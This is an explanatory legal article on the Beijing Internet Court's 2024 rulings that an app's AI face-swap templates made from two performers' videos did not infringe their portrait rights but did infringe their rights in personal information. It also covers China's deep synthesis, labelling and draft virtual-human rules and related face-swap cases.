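# Beijing Internet Court rulings on AI face-swapping apps and personal information

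## How face-swap templates work and which Chinese laws protect a performer

A face-swap template is a prepared video into which an app's user can insert their own face. On 20 June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided two suits by short-video performers against the operator of an app that sold templates made from their footage. The court held that the templates did not infringe the performers' portrait rights, because other faces had replaced theirs, but that making the templates without consent infringed their rights in personal information.

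Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, named the performers as Liao and Wu, models who make videos about traditional Chinese aesthetics. Understanding the split result requires knowing what a face swap does to a video and how the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law define what they protect.

### The court and the weight of its judgments

The Beijing Internet Court is one of three Chinese courts that specialise in online disputes, along with those in Hangzhou and Guangzhou. It hears online cases in Beijing that would otherwise go to the basic-level courts, the lowest tier, according to a Supreme People's Court notice carried in Huanqiu's *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*. Its rulings on Liao and Wu were therefore first-instance judgments, as the law firm Taylor Wessing noted. Neither side appealed in Liao's case, and the judgment took effect.

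Liao filed the case as an online infringement dispute, a category the court has heard since 2018. A revision to the court's jurisdiction made disputes over personal information and privacy a separate category on 1 November 2025, according to Marks & Clerk's *China adjusts internet court jurisdiction for digital disputes*. The same revision removed copyright disputes over works published online, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025). A performer who wanted to claim copyright in the video would now have to file in another court.

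China has a civil law system, in which statutes are the main source of law and one court's judgment does not bind another. Courts do publish "typical cases" as non-binding guidance for other courts and the public. In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court included Liao's case among the eight AI disputes in its *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* adds that typical cases which the Supreme People's Court has not itself designated as typical may have limited authority. The Supreme People's Court had designated two of the eight, one about a cloned voice and one about an AI companion, but not Liao's.

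### From a performer's video to a user's clip

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, often 25 or 30 a second, and face-swapping software processes them in order. In each frame, it finds a face and locates points on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the outline of the lips and jaw. It uses the arrangement of these points to work out the face's position, angle and expression. The software takes another person's distinguishing features from a separate photo and generates a face that combines them with the position, angle and expression of the face in the video. It then blends the new face into the frame so that skin tone and shadow match at the edges. Products differ in the details, and many perform several of these steps in a single neural network.

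The Beijing Internet Court described only the blending stage, in which an algorithm fuses features from a new still picture with some of the facial features and expressions in the original video. This is the stage that matters for the legal argument, because the software must read the original face before it can reproduce that face's expressions, such as a smile, on the new one.

For example, an app's operator might copy a ten-second video in which a performer in period costume crosses a courtyard, turns to the camera and smiles. The operator replaces the performer's face with a stand-in's, taken from a photo, and puts the resulting clip in the app's catalogue as a template. A paying user then chooses the template and uploads a selfie. The app replaces the stand-in's face with the user's, and the user receives a clip in which they appear to cross the courtyard.

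Liao's case followed this pattern. The operator had connected its app to another company's face-swapping service, and users paid a membership fee to unlock all the swapping functions.

Much of the original performance remains after the face swaps. When the court compared the templates with Liao's videos, it found the same make-up, hairstyle, costume, movements, lighting and camera cuts, but different faces. Some of the performer's expression probably carries over too, because each swap takes its expression from the video it starts with. A follower who knew the original might well guess where the template came from. But the performer's own face goes into the software only in the first swap, because the video used in the second already shows the stand-in's face.

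### The portrait right

Book Four of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since 1 January 2021, contains the portrait right, or "right to likeness" in the official English translation. Article 1018 allows a natural person to make, use and publicise their own portrait and to authorise others to do so. It defines a portrait as the external image of a specific natural person, in a medium such as film, sculpture or drawing, from which others can identify that person.

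The definition does not limit that last element, recognisability, to the face. Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, which covers 2018 to 2023, includes a holding that the portrait right covers identifiable pictures of body parts. In another case, the court found infringement where virtual characters in a game reproduced the identifiable image of film and television characters. A performer whose face is missing from a template can therefore still argue that what remains identifies them. This argument is difficult because another person could appear in the same costume, make-up and lighting.

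Article 1019 prohibits infringing another person's portrait right by vilifying or defacing the portrait, forging it with information technology, or similar means. It also prohibits making, using or publicising another person's portrait without their consent, unless a law provides otherwise. Its second paragraph applies the consent rule to people who own rights in the picture, so a photographer needs the sitter's agreement before publishing the photo. Similarly, an app operator that had licensed a video from its copyright owner would still need the performer's consent to show the performer in it.

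The ban on forgery plainly covers deepfakes that put a person's face into a scene where that person never was. With a template, the operator instead removes the performer's face, which Article 1019 does not mention. The article's list is open-ended, but the conduct must still infringe the claimant's portrait right, so an operator can argue that once nobody can recognise the performer, there is no portrait of them left to forge. The performer can reply that the operator fed recognisable footage into the software, which on a literal reading of "use" is already a use of the portrait, whatever the finished clip shows.

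Article 1020 lists acts that need no consent if done reasonably:

- using portraits already public for personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or research
- unavoidable use in news reporting
- use by state bodies in carrying out their duties
- unavoidable use in showing a public setting
- other use that protects the public interest or the person portrayed

Selling templates to app members fits none of these. The operator's realistic defence is that the template is not a portrait of the claimant.

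Damages for infringing a person's portrait rights fall under the general rule in Article 1165, which makes a person liable for damage caused by infringing another's civil rights through fault. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, quotes this rule in a summary of another Chinese face-swap case. Under Article 998, judges must weigh the occupations of both sides, the reach of the act, the degree of fault, and the act's purpose, method and consequences. Claims for an apology or an end to the infringement have no time limit under Article 995.

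### The Personal Information Protection Law

The NPC Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) took effect on 1 November 2021. Article 4 defines personal information as information, recorded electronically or by other means, that relates to an identified or identifiable natural person. Article 1034 of the Civil Code defines it by whether the information can identify someone, alone or combined with other information. A clear video of a performer's face meets both definitions. Article 4 also defines processing, which includes collecting, storing, using, altering, transmitting, providing, publishing and deleting personal information.

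None of this depends on whether an audience can recognise the performer afterwards, and the two rights differ on this point. Article 4 excludes anonymised information, which Article 73 defines as information altered so that it cannot identify a specific person and cannot be restored. An operator might argue that the first swap anonymises the footage. Even if the finished template met that strict definition, the operator would have copied the original and run it through the software while the performer was still identifiable.

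Article 13 allows processing only on one of seven legal bases: consent; contracts with the person and staff management; statutory duties; emergencies; news reporting in the public interest; information already public; and further cases that other laws provide for. Under Article 14, consent must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed, and a change in the purpose or method of processing, or in the type of information, requires new consent. A performer's consent to appear in a clothing shop's advertisement therefore does not cover use as a face-swap template.

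For people who post their own videos, the legal basis most open to argument is that the information is already public. Article 27 lets a company process such information within a reasonable scope unless the person has expressly refused, but the company must obtain consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights and interests. Article 1036 of the Civil Code has a similar rule, framed as an exemption from liability. Drafting reports reprinted in the official gazette text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保護法* (2021), show that the legislature reworded Article 27 in August 2021 to bring it closer to the Code. A performer who has already posted a video can therefore still end this permission by expressly refusing.

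Stricter rules apply to sensitive personal information, which Article 28 defines as information whose leak or illegal use could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The article lists biometric information as an example. A company may process sensitive information only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and under strict protective measures. Article 29 requires separate consent, meaning consent to that particular act rather than to general terms. Article 30 requires the company to explain why the processing is necessary and how it affects the person, and Article 55 requires an impact assessment beforehand. The law does not define biometric information, so it is unclear whether the term covers footage processed by face-swapping software, which measures a face without necessarily trying to identify the person.

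Operators often buy in the swapping technology, as Liao's opponent did, but the company that sets the purpose of the processing remains responsible even when another company's software does the swapping. The law defines a personal information processor as the party that independently decides the purpose and method of processing (Article 73). When a processor hires a contractor, which is called entrusted processing, Article 21 requires the two to agree on the purpose, duration, method, types of information and safeguards. The processor must supervise the work, and the contractor must stay within the agreement. During the drafting, some legislators, government departments and experts pointed out that a contractor is not a "processor" under the law but should still have to keep the information secure, and Article 59 now imposes that duty. If two companies decide the purpose and method together,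 Article 20 makes them jointly liable for any damage.

Article 72 exempts a natural person who processes personal information for personal or household affairs. This seems to cover a user who performs the second swap to make a clip to show the family. The exemption does not cover the business that supplies the template.

Article 69 reverses the usual burden of proving fault in a claim for damages. If a company's processing infringes a person's rights in personal information and causes damage, the company is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. An earlier draft provided only that a company that proved this could have its liability reduced or lifted. In April 2021 the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed the presumption of fault instead. The court bases damages on the person's loss or the company's gain, or sets a sum according to the circumstances if both are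 hard to establish. These rules help a performer in practice because the operator holds most of the evidence about how it made the template and what it earned.

| | Portrait right (Civil Code) | Rights in personal information (Personal Information Protection Law) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Control over making, using and publicising one's recognisable image (Arts. 1018–1019) | Control over how others handle information relating to an identifiable person (Arts. 2, 4) |
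| What a claimant must show | That the image identifies them and that the operator made, used, publicised or forged it without consent; for damages, also fault and harm (Art. 1165) | That the operator processed their information without a legal basis; for damages, also harm, with fault presumed (Arts. 13, 69) |
| What defence is open | Nobody can recognise the claimant; the claimant consented; Art. 1020 permits the use | The claimant consented; the information was public and the use reasonable (Art. 27); another legal basis applies; for damages, the operator proves it was not at fault |

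## The two Beijing rulings of June 2024

### The suits and the operator's defences

Liao and Wu separately sued a Beijing technology company in early 2023, after each discovered that its app was offering her videos to paying users as face-swap templates. Because the claims were similar and the defendant was the same, the court heard the two suits together to save time and legal costs, according to *Face-swapping app fined for infringements* (Cao, 2024). It then issued a judgment in each. Sun Mingxi, one of the judges, called the outcome Beijing's first judgment on infringement by AI face-swapping software.

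The main source for the reasoning is the summary of Liao's case that the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025. Liao had a large following across several platforms. Without her permission, the operator made templates from a series of videos in which she appeared and uploaded the templates to its app. She claimed that this infringed her portrait right and her rights in personal information, and asked for a written apology and compensation for economic loss and mental distress.

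Taylor Wessing reported that anyone could watch the original videos online, but that they carried a clear notice forbidding their use in any paid software. The notice covered this app because the operator charged users a membership fee.

The operator raised three defences:

- It had obtained the videos from lawful sources.
- The faces in the templates were not the plaintiffs' faces, so the templates did not infringe their portrait rights.
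- Another company supplied the face-swapping technology, so the operator had not processed the plaintiffs' personal information.

The court accepted the argument about the faces but rejected the one about the other company. Cao reported that the operator offered no evidence of a lawful source. Even a licence from the owner of Liao's footage might not have protected the operator. In another case in the same collection, a media company owned the copyright in a voice actor's recordings and let a software company build a synthetic voice from them. The court held that the copyright did not include a right to authorise AI use of the actor's voice. By the same logic, a licence for the footage would not have amounted to Liao's consent to the processing of her face.

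At the hearing on 20 June 2024, the women presented their photos and videos and app templates with the same clothing and hairstyles. Cao described the templates as videos from which AI had erased the women's faces so that users could add their own. According to the court's summary, however, the operator had already inserted other faces from photos it supplied. This matters to the portrait claim because someone browsing the templates saw another person's face rather than a blank space.

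### Why the templates did not infringe the portrait right

The court began with recognisability, reasoning that a portrait must identify a specific person and that the face is its core. Other traits, such as a distinctive body part, a voice or a highly recognisable movement, can also count if they correspond to a particular person. Liao could therefore have won without her face appearing in the templates, if something else in them had identified her.

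Much of the content of her videos remained in the templates, but the court held that the make-up, hairstyle, costume, lighting and camera cuts could be separated from any particular person. It contrasted them with the elements of personality that people are born with.

The court then reasoned that the general public would take the person in the template to be someone unconnected with the case, because the operator had replaced Liao's face. It concluded that the operator had used Liao's video but not her portrait.

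On the remaining issue, the court held that supplying the templates to users did not violate the Civil Code's ban on vilifying, defacing or forging a portrait. Judge Sun told Cao that the app had removed the women's faces and had not distorted, defamed or forged them. On this reading, removing a face from a video does not count as forgery, even though the operator used the same technology that others use to make deepfakes.

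It makes sense to separate a performer's style from her portrait, because if costume and lighting counted as part of a portrait, the first performer to popularise a look could stop others from wearing it. Liao and Wu, for example, worked in a genre that draws on historical dress, which belongs to nobody. The court may have had something like this in mind when it wrote that its approach protected individuals while leaving reasonable room for AI technology and new industries. An operator that hired its own actor and filmed her in a similar costume would infringe neither Liao's portrait right nor her rights in personal information.

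The court's treatment of movement is less convincing. It accepted that a highly recognisable movement can form part of a portrait, and it found that the movements in the templates matched those in Liao's videos. But it left movement out when it listed the elements that could be separated from her, which were make-up, hairstyle, costume, lighting and camera cuts. According to Taylor Wessing, the templates reproduced the performers' movements and physical appearance, but viewers could not identify them because the faces were different, which partly explains the omission. The court probably thought that Liao's movements were too ordinary to identify her, since many performers in period costume turn and smile at the camera, whereas a dancer with a signature routine would have a stronger case.

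The distinction between using a video and using a portrait is also open to challenge, because on a literal reading of the Civil Code, the operator used Liao's portrait when it fed recognisable footage into the software. The court judged the portrait claim by the finished template. This keeps the portrait right focused on what an audience sees and leaves the handling of the footage to the law on personal information. However, it also allows an operator to copy a performer's image for commercial use without infringing her portrait right, as long as it replaces her face before anyone else sees the result.

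### Whether followers could still recognise the performer

Followers who knew Liao's originals might recognise details in a template that a stranger would miss, so the outcome could depend on whose recognition counts. The court's summary referred to the general public. Global Times' *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information* (2024) described the test more loosely, as recognition by "a certain range of the public", which could include a performer's followers.

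The same court has accepted recognition by smaller audiences in other AI cases. In the voice actor's case, it held that a synthetic voice is recognisable if the general public or the public in the relevant field can link it to the speaker. In a case about an education expert whose cloned voice advertised books, the court found it sufficient that a certain range of listeners could make the connection.

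A third case involved an even smaller group, the members of a photography chat. One member used AI to turn another's profile photo into a revealing anime-style picture and posted it to the chat. The court found that this infringed the other member's portrait right because people in the chat could tell whom the picture showed, partly from the figure's appearance and partly from the surrounding conversation.

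Liao's followers would also have had context, but recognising a video is different from recognising the person in it. The anime picture kept the claimant's face shape, pose and styling, and nothing in it suggested a different person. A follower who saw one of the templates would more likely think that somebody had put another face on Liao's video. That follower would still know that the body and performance were hers, so Liao could argue that the template was an image of her. The court's summary contains no finding on what followers would have recognised.

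Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the audience should depend on which interest the claimant wants to protect. Ruan, a legal scholar at Renmin University of China, discusses disputes over images that lack the person's facial features. Ruan says the existing approach, in which judges assess all the features of an image together, relies too heavily on their discretion and makes results hard to predict. Ruan instead proposes a separate standard for each of three interests. The last column below applies these standards to Liao's templates.

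| Interest | Ruan's standard | Likely result for Liao's templates |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | The person can recognise the image as their own | Probably met, since Liao recognised her own videos |
| Identity | People familiar with the person can be confident that the image shows that person and nobody else | Uncertain: followers may know the performance, but the face is someone else's |
| Commercial value | The general public can recognise the person immediately, without the original for comparison | Not met, since strangers would see a different person |

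Liao's complaint was largely commercial, because the operator was making money from her videos. On the commercial part of her claim, Ruan's scheme leads to the same result as the court's reasoning. The strict standard makes sense if a portrait's commercial value lies in its power to attract the public, since a face can't attract people who can't see it.

The two approaches would give different results if a template humiliated the performer. Suppose an operator made a sexualised template from Liao's footage and replaced her face. Strangers would not know who she was, so her portrait claim would fail under a test based on recognition by the general public. Liao and her followers might still recognise her body, and under Ruan's dignity standard, her own recognition would be enough.

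That standard depends on what the claimant says she can recognise, which a court would find difficult to check. It also fits awkwardly with the Civil Code's definition of a portrait, which depends on whether an image makes a specific person identifiable. A claimant may not need to rely on the standard anyway. The person who posted the anime picture to the chat group also sent the claimant more pictures privately, including one with three arms. The court held that these infringed her general personality right, which protects human dignity, and did not need to decide whether anyone else could recognise her in them. A performer humiliated by a template could try the same claim.

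### Why making the templates infringed rights in personal information

For the personal information claim, the court examined how the operator had made the templates. The operator had collected videos containing Liao's facial information and replaced her face with one from a photo it supplied, blending the new face with some of her features and expressions. The court held that this involved collecting, using and analysing Liao's personal information, which amounted to processing. The operator did not have her consent, so it had infringed her rights.

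The finding on personal information does not contradict the portrait holding, because processing can be unlawful whether or not its result identifies anyone. Any trace of Liao's expressions left in the templates was too slight for viewers to recognise her. But for the personal information claim, the blending helped show that the software had analysed her face rather than simply covering it.

Taylor Wessing reported that the operator's defence that another company had done the swapping failed because the operator had decided the manner and scope of the processing. Global Times also reported that the operator had entrusted a technology company with creating the templates. The facts in the court's summary support the view that the operator controlled the processing. The operator chose Liao's videos, supplied the replacement faces, put the templates in its app and sold access to them, while the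 other company provided the service that performed the swap. The women sued only the operator, so the court did not have to decide whether the other company was also liable.

The fact that the videos were already public did not help the operator either. The Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of public information unless the person has expressly refused, and the notice on the footage looks like such a refusal. According to Taylor Wessing, the court relied on the notice, the commercial purpose and the operator's failure to prove that the performers had consented. The court linked consent to people's rights to know and decide how their information is handled, which are meant to prevent leaks and misuse.

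It is harder to tell how much the notice contributed to the result. The court's summary of the case bases the infringement on processing without consent, and does not mention the notice or that the videos were public. If that is the whole reason, a performer who posts videos without a notice has the same protection as Liao. If the notice was essential, such a performer would have to show that selling face-swap templates goes beyond reasonable use, or that it has a major effect on her rights and interests. She would have a good argument on reasonable use, because people who post a video for others to watch do not ordinarily expect a company to sell it with a different face.

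The published accounts do not show that the court classed the women's faces as sensitive personal information. The court's summary refers to "facial information" and to personal information in general, but never uses the word "sensitive". Taylor Wessing reported only that the facial features in the footage met the law's definition of personal information. The court did not need to decide whether they were also sensitive, because the operator had no consent at all and so failed even the ordinary consent rule. The classification would matter if a performer had accepted general terms that allowed an app to edit her videos. Those terms might satisfy the ordinary rule, but not the requirement of separate consent for sensitive information.

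### The apology, the damages and the right to appeal

The court ordered the operator to stop the infringement, apologise and pay compensation. Cao put the payment at 3,500 yuan (about $482), with 2,500 yuan for economic losses and 1,000 yuan for mental anguish. Cao called it a fine, but because it compensated the women for these harms, it was damages rather than a penalty paid to the state.

It is unclear whether 3,500 yuan was the total or the amount each woman received. Cao wrote of the economic losses "of the two women", which suggests a joint total, or 1,750 yuan each if split equally. But the court issued two judgments, and each would normally contain its own award. If Cao took the figure from one of two identical judgments, the operator owed 7,000 yuan altogether. The court's summary covers only Liao's case and gives no amounts.

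The summary also describes the damages differently. It says that the operator had to compensate Liao for "mental losses" and pay her a solatium, which is a payment for mental suffering. Neither term covers economic loss. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which contains an English translation of the summary, merges the two into compensation for emotional distress. However, Cao and Global Times both reported within a day of the judgments that the compensation covered economic as well as mental losses. Courts also commonly pair economic loss with a solatium, while listing mental harm twice would serve little purpose. The summary most likely contains a drafting error and should say "economic losses" instead of "mental losses".

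Either way, the sum was small for a company that sold memberships. Sun Hui, a legal scholar at Yunnan University who is not the judge in this case, studied 41 Chinese judgments involving deepfake apps in *Rights infringements and institutional responses to deepfake commercial application software* (2025). Sun concluded that courts were struggling to curb infringement, partly because civil liability was too weak a deterrent, and noted that companies have an advantage over individuals in litigation. The award to Liao and Wu fits this pattern. They waited more than a year for judgment, and an operator could treat a payment of this size as a minor business expense unless many performers sued. The order to stop may have cost the operator more, if it had to withdraw popular templates.

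Liao's judgment is final because neither side appealed. Wu's may well be final too, given how similar the claims and the defendant were, but the published accounts do not confirm it. Global Times reported on 20 June 2024 that the appeal period was still running, and the summary that later confirmed the outcome in Liao's case does not mention Wu.

### The work that went into the videos

Neither holding compensated the women for the work of making the videos. After the trial, Judge Sun told Global Times that the operator had profited from the make-up, clothing, hairstyles, lighting and camera cuts. She said these elements were not personal to the performers in the legal sense, but using them without permission took advantage of other people's labour. Those who hold rights in that labour could bring a claim based on their work, their competitive interests or other rights.

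The court made the same point in its summary of Liao's case, where it left any claim over the creative work to "the relevant rights holder". That could be the performer, a photographer, a studio or an employer. The court described the videos as Liao's own creations, so she may have been entitled to bring such a claim, but her suit concerned only her portrait and personal information. In Shanghai, a photographer who held the copyright in 13 videos sued a developer for using them in a face-swapping applet, according to CMS's *China* (2026).

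## What China's deep synthesis rules require of a face-swapping app

China has rules written for services like the app that Liao and Wu sued, in addition to the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, which apply to businesses of every kind. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Services* (2022) jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and it includes face replacement.

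China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* classifies the Provisions as a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes and State Council regulations. Under Article 2, those higher laws prevail where they provide otherwise. The Provisions can therefore add to an operator's duties but cannot lower the Personal Information Protection Law's standard of consent.

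### Whom the Provisions bind

Article 23 does not define face replacement separately. It lists it, alongside face generation and pose manipulation, among the technologies for generating or editing biometric features in images and video. The article also defines three roles:

- A service provider offers a deep synthesis service.
- A technical supporter supplies technology for such a service.
- A user makes, copies, publishes or spreads information with such a service.

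Providers, technical supporters and users can all be organisations or individuals. In Liao's case, the operator was the provider, the company that supplied the app's face-swapping service was the technical supporter, and the paying members were users. The roles can overlap. The operator also used the other company's technology to make its templates, so it was arguably a user as well.

### Whose consent the app must ask for

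Article 14 applies to providers and technical supporters that offer a function for editing biometric information, such as faces or voices. They must prompt users to notify the person being edited, as the law requires, and to obtain that person's separate consent. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, advises companies to build a separate consent pop-up into the editing process.

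This arrangement works for an app whose users supply their own footage. Someone who wants to put their face on a friend's holiday video sees the prompt and can ask the friend for permission. The arrangement works poorly for templates, because the operator chooses the footage and the software swaps faces twice.

| | First swap: making the template | Second swap: making a member's clip |
|---|---|---|
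| Who orders the swap | The operator | The member |
| Whose face the software removes | The performer's | The stand-in's |
| Whose face the software adds | The stand-in's | Usually the member's own |
| Who would see an Article 14 prompt | The operator, if it counts as a user | The member |

In the second swap, the person being edited was the stand-in, because Article 14 concerns biometric information and the only face left to replace was the stand-in's. Liao could argue that the software was still editing her, since the clip showed her body and movements. Even if she were right, a member who saw the prompt would not know whom to ask for consent.

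In the first swap, Liao was plainly the person being edited, because the software read her face and replaced it. But Article 14 requires a provider to prompt its users, and an operator that makes its own templates would only be prompting itself, so the duty, read literally, does not apply to the operator.

A regulator could get around this by treating the operator as a user of the other company's technology. That company would then have had to prompt the operator to obtain Liao's consent. This reading works only if supplying the technology to another business counts as a deep synthesis service, rather than as technical support for one. A regulator could also rely on the article's purpose, since it would be odd if an operator had to tell its members to get consent but could do the same editing itself without it.

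On any of these readings, the operator still needed Liao's consent under the Personal Information Protection Law, as the court held.

The court's summary left open whether performers' footage is sensitive personal information. Article 14 gives some support for saying it is, because it treats a face as biometric information when an app edits it, and the Personal Information Protection Law lists biometric information as sensitive. A departmental rule cannot settle the meaning of a statute, but this one shows how three regulators understood the term. A performer could cite it to argue that general terms allowing an app to "edit" her videos are not enough.

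### Security assessments, labels and algorithm filing

Under Article 15, a provider or technical supporter that supplies "models, templates and other tools" for generating or editing faces must carry out a security assessment or commission a professional body to do so. A face-swap template seems to fit this description, since its only function is to let a user change the face in it. The article does not say what the assessment must cover or require the company to check that the person in the original footage agreed. The impact assessment under the Personal Information Protection Law is more useful to a performer because it concerns the effect on the individual.

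Article 17 requires a prominent label telling viewers that a face-swapped video is synthetic if the video could confuse or mislead the public. Liao's portrait claim failed because the public would see a stranger in the template. That finding is also a good reason to require a label, because viewers would believe the stranger had given Liao's performance. But a label would not have made up for the lack of consent, and an operator could label every template correctly and still infringe the performer's rights in personal information.

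Article 19 requires providers to file their algorithms with the regulator and display the filing number in the app if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that the Provisions do not define. An app that only lets members download clips can reasonably argue that it is exempt, but one with a public feed cannot. That argument may not succeed in practice, since 黄 (2026) notes in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* that local regulators apply the phrase loosely. Technical supporters must also follow the filing rules.

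Several other duties could help a performer who finds herself in a template. The provider must review users' inputs and the software's output (Article 10) and offer a convenient way for the public to complain (Article 12). App stores must check an app's security assessment and filing, and can remove apps that break the rules (Article 13). A performer could therefore complain to the app, the store and the regulator without going to court.

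### What regulators can do and what a court can award

The Provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 refers to the penalties in other laws and administrative regulations, with heavier punishment for violations with serious consequences and criminal liability for crimes. Under Article 21, regulators that find a significant information security risk can order a company to suspend account registration, content updates or other services until it fixes the problem.

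The larger fines come from Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows up to 1 million yuan if a company refuses to correct a violation, and up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. These sums are far larger than the award to Liao and Wu, but they go to the state. The Provisions contain no right to compensation, and a performer cannot make a regulator investigate her case first.

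Recent enforcement has also concentrated on a different problem, AI impersonation of public figures. 刁 (2026), in *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题*, reported in November that internet regulators had directed a clean-up that removed more than 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts. Some accounts used celebrities' faces and cloned voices to sell goods, and one generated scenes of well-known people in vulgar dances. These accounts profited because viewers recognised the person, so a campaign against impersonation would probably miss a template operator, who profits from a performance after hiding who gave it.

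The court's ruling gives the performer a claim of her own against the company that made the template. It may also help regulators. Article 6 of the Provisions bans using deep synthesis services to infringe other people's lawful rights, but it does not specify which rights a performer keeps after her face is replaced. The ruling provides a non-binding answer.

The court did not need the Provisions to reach that answer. Its published summary relies on the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, as one would expect in a private suit. Under a 2009 Supreme People's Court rule, civil judgments must cite statutes or judicial interpretations as their basis, and may use a departmental rule only in their reasoning. The full judgment could still mention the Provisions in its reasoning, but the summary does not show whether it does.

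Timing may be another reason the Provisions were left out. Liao and Wu sued in early 2023, just after the Provisions took effect on 10 January. The operator had already made the templates by then, quite possibly before the Provisions took effect, though the published accounts give no date. Chinese rules do not normally apply to earlier conduct, but the operator would still have had to comply from 10 January for as long as it kept offering face swaps to members.

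### The 2025 labelling measures

The *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), or labelling measures, have added detail to the labelling duty since 1 September 2025. The same three bodies issued them with the National Radio and Television Administration. The measures require both explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is text, sound or a graphic that users can readily notice. Article 4 requires one on content covered by Article 17 of the Provisions, including face-swapped video. An implicit label is in the file's data, where users would not easily notice it.

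According to 解 and colleagues, the implicit label must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. This could help a performer who finds a clip on a video platform identify the app that produced it. Liao and Wu knew whom to sue because they had found their videos in the app, but a performer who sees only a member's finished clip may not know. The label doesn't identify the original footage, so she would still have to prove that the clip came from her video, probably by comparing the two.

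### The draft measures on digital virtual humans

On 3 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on digital virtual humans, such as AI presenters and virtual idols. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) translates the definition of a digital virtual human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance, has characteristics such as a voice, behaviour or personality, and is driven by a real person or by computation.

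A face-swap template probably does not qualify as a virtual human. It is a fixed recording of a real performance with one part changed, which most people would not call a virtual human. One could argue that a real person drives it, since the stand-in's face moves as Liao's did. CTILS also mentions unauthorised face-swapping among the abuses that the draft addresses, so a regulator might take a broader view.

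The draft's consent rule suits templates better than Article 14 of the Provisions does. 黄 explains that draft Article 7 would require any organisation or individual to obtain separate consent before using someone's sensitive personal information for modelling or generating an image. This duty falls on whoever uses the information, so an operator could not avoid it by arguing that it had no user to prompt. The performer would still have to show that her footage was sensitive personal information.

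The draft would also require a company to cancel a digital human once the person it is based on withdrew consent, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). If the rule covered templates, an operator with a valid licence could lose a popular template at any time. 黄 recommends that contracts set out in advance what happens on withdrawal, including how the company deletes data and handles existing material. An operator that sells templates would also need to decide what happens to clips its members have already made.

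The proposed fines are modest. According to CTILS, Article 24 of the draft starts with warnings and orders to correct violations. Companies that refuse to comply, or whose violations are serious, would face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan would apply only to violations that endanger life or health and cause harm, which a face-swap template would rarely do.

The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and the draft does not appear to have become law by early December. It was still pending on 5 August, when 陈 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, called for it to take effect soon. 陈, a law professor at Nankai University, praised how the draft divides responsibility among technical supporters, providers, users and platforms. But CTILS argued that the duties of technical supporters, providers and users are too similar, and that small companies would struggle with requirements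 designed for large platforms.

The 2023 Provisions appear to be unamended. 解 and colleagues treated them as current law in April 2026 and mentioned no changes. But one of the regulations they are based on is being revised. In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration opened a second consultation on the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, with comments due by 2 August. A new version could lead regulators to update the Provisions, but until they do, a template operator still only has to prompt its users under Article 14.

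## Other Chinese rulings on swapped faces and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidance

In other Chinese disputes over swapped or altered faces, the outcome has depended on what viewers could see and which right the claimant invoked. The table lists four of these disputes alongside Liao's case.

| Case | What viewers saw | Right invoked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng v a Chongqing technology company (2023) | Peng's own image, offered for swapping | Portrait right | Apology and 3,000 yuan |
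| Photographer v applet developer, Shanghai Jiading (2024) | The photographer's videos with other faces | Copyright | 7,500 yuan |
| Liao v app operator, Beijing (2024) | Liao's videos with other faces | Portrait right; rights in personal information | Lost on portrait, won on personal information |
| Cheng v Sun, Beijing (published 2025) | An anime-style version of Cheng's profile photo | Portrait, reputation and general personality rights | Apology and damages for mental harm |
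| Actress v two companies, Beijing (2026) | A drama character who closely resembled her | Portrait right | Apology and damages for financial loss |

### Cases in which the claimant stayed recognisable

Peng sued a company whose app let paying members swap faces. The company had, without asking Peng, put Peng's image into the app for members to use. On 19 May 2023, the Chongqing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court held in a final judgment that this commercial use infringed Peng's portrait right, according to WIPO's summary.

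The Chongqing company and Liao's operator ran similar businesses, but Peng's image went into the app with the face intact, whereas Liao's operator first replaced the face in her videos. An operator can therefore avoid a portrait claim by replacing the face before publishing, but doing so made Liao's operator liable under the Personal Information Protection Law. Peng seems not to have raised personal information, since the summary lists only provisions of the Civil Code.

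Peng asked for more than 50,000 yuan and received 3,000, close to the 3,500 yuan reported for Liao and Wu. The courts and facts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing the portrait claim may not have cost Liao much money. The Chongqing ruling also helps claimants when defendants say that an app store no longer carries the app. A court can consider whether the app is still available elsewhere, whether the company still updates it, and who runs it and collects the fees.

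In a 2026 case before the Beijing Internet Court, an actress found that software had added her face to a character in a 44-episode short drama, a serial told in brief episodes. Viewers thought she had taken part and discussed it online. Cao (2026) reported in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* that she sued the production company and the company that ran the video platform.

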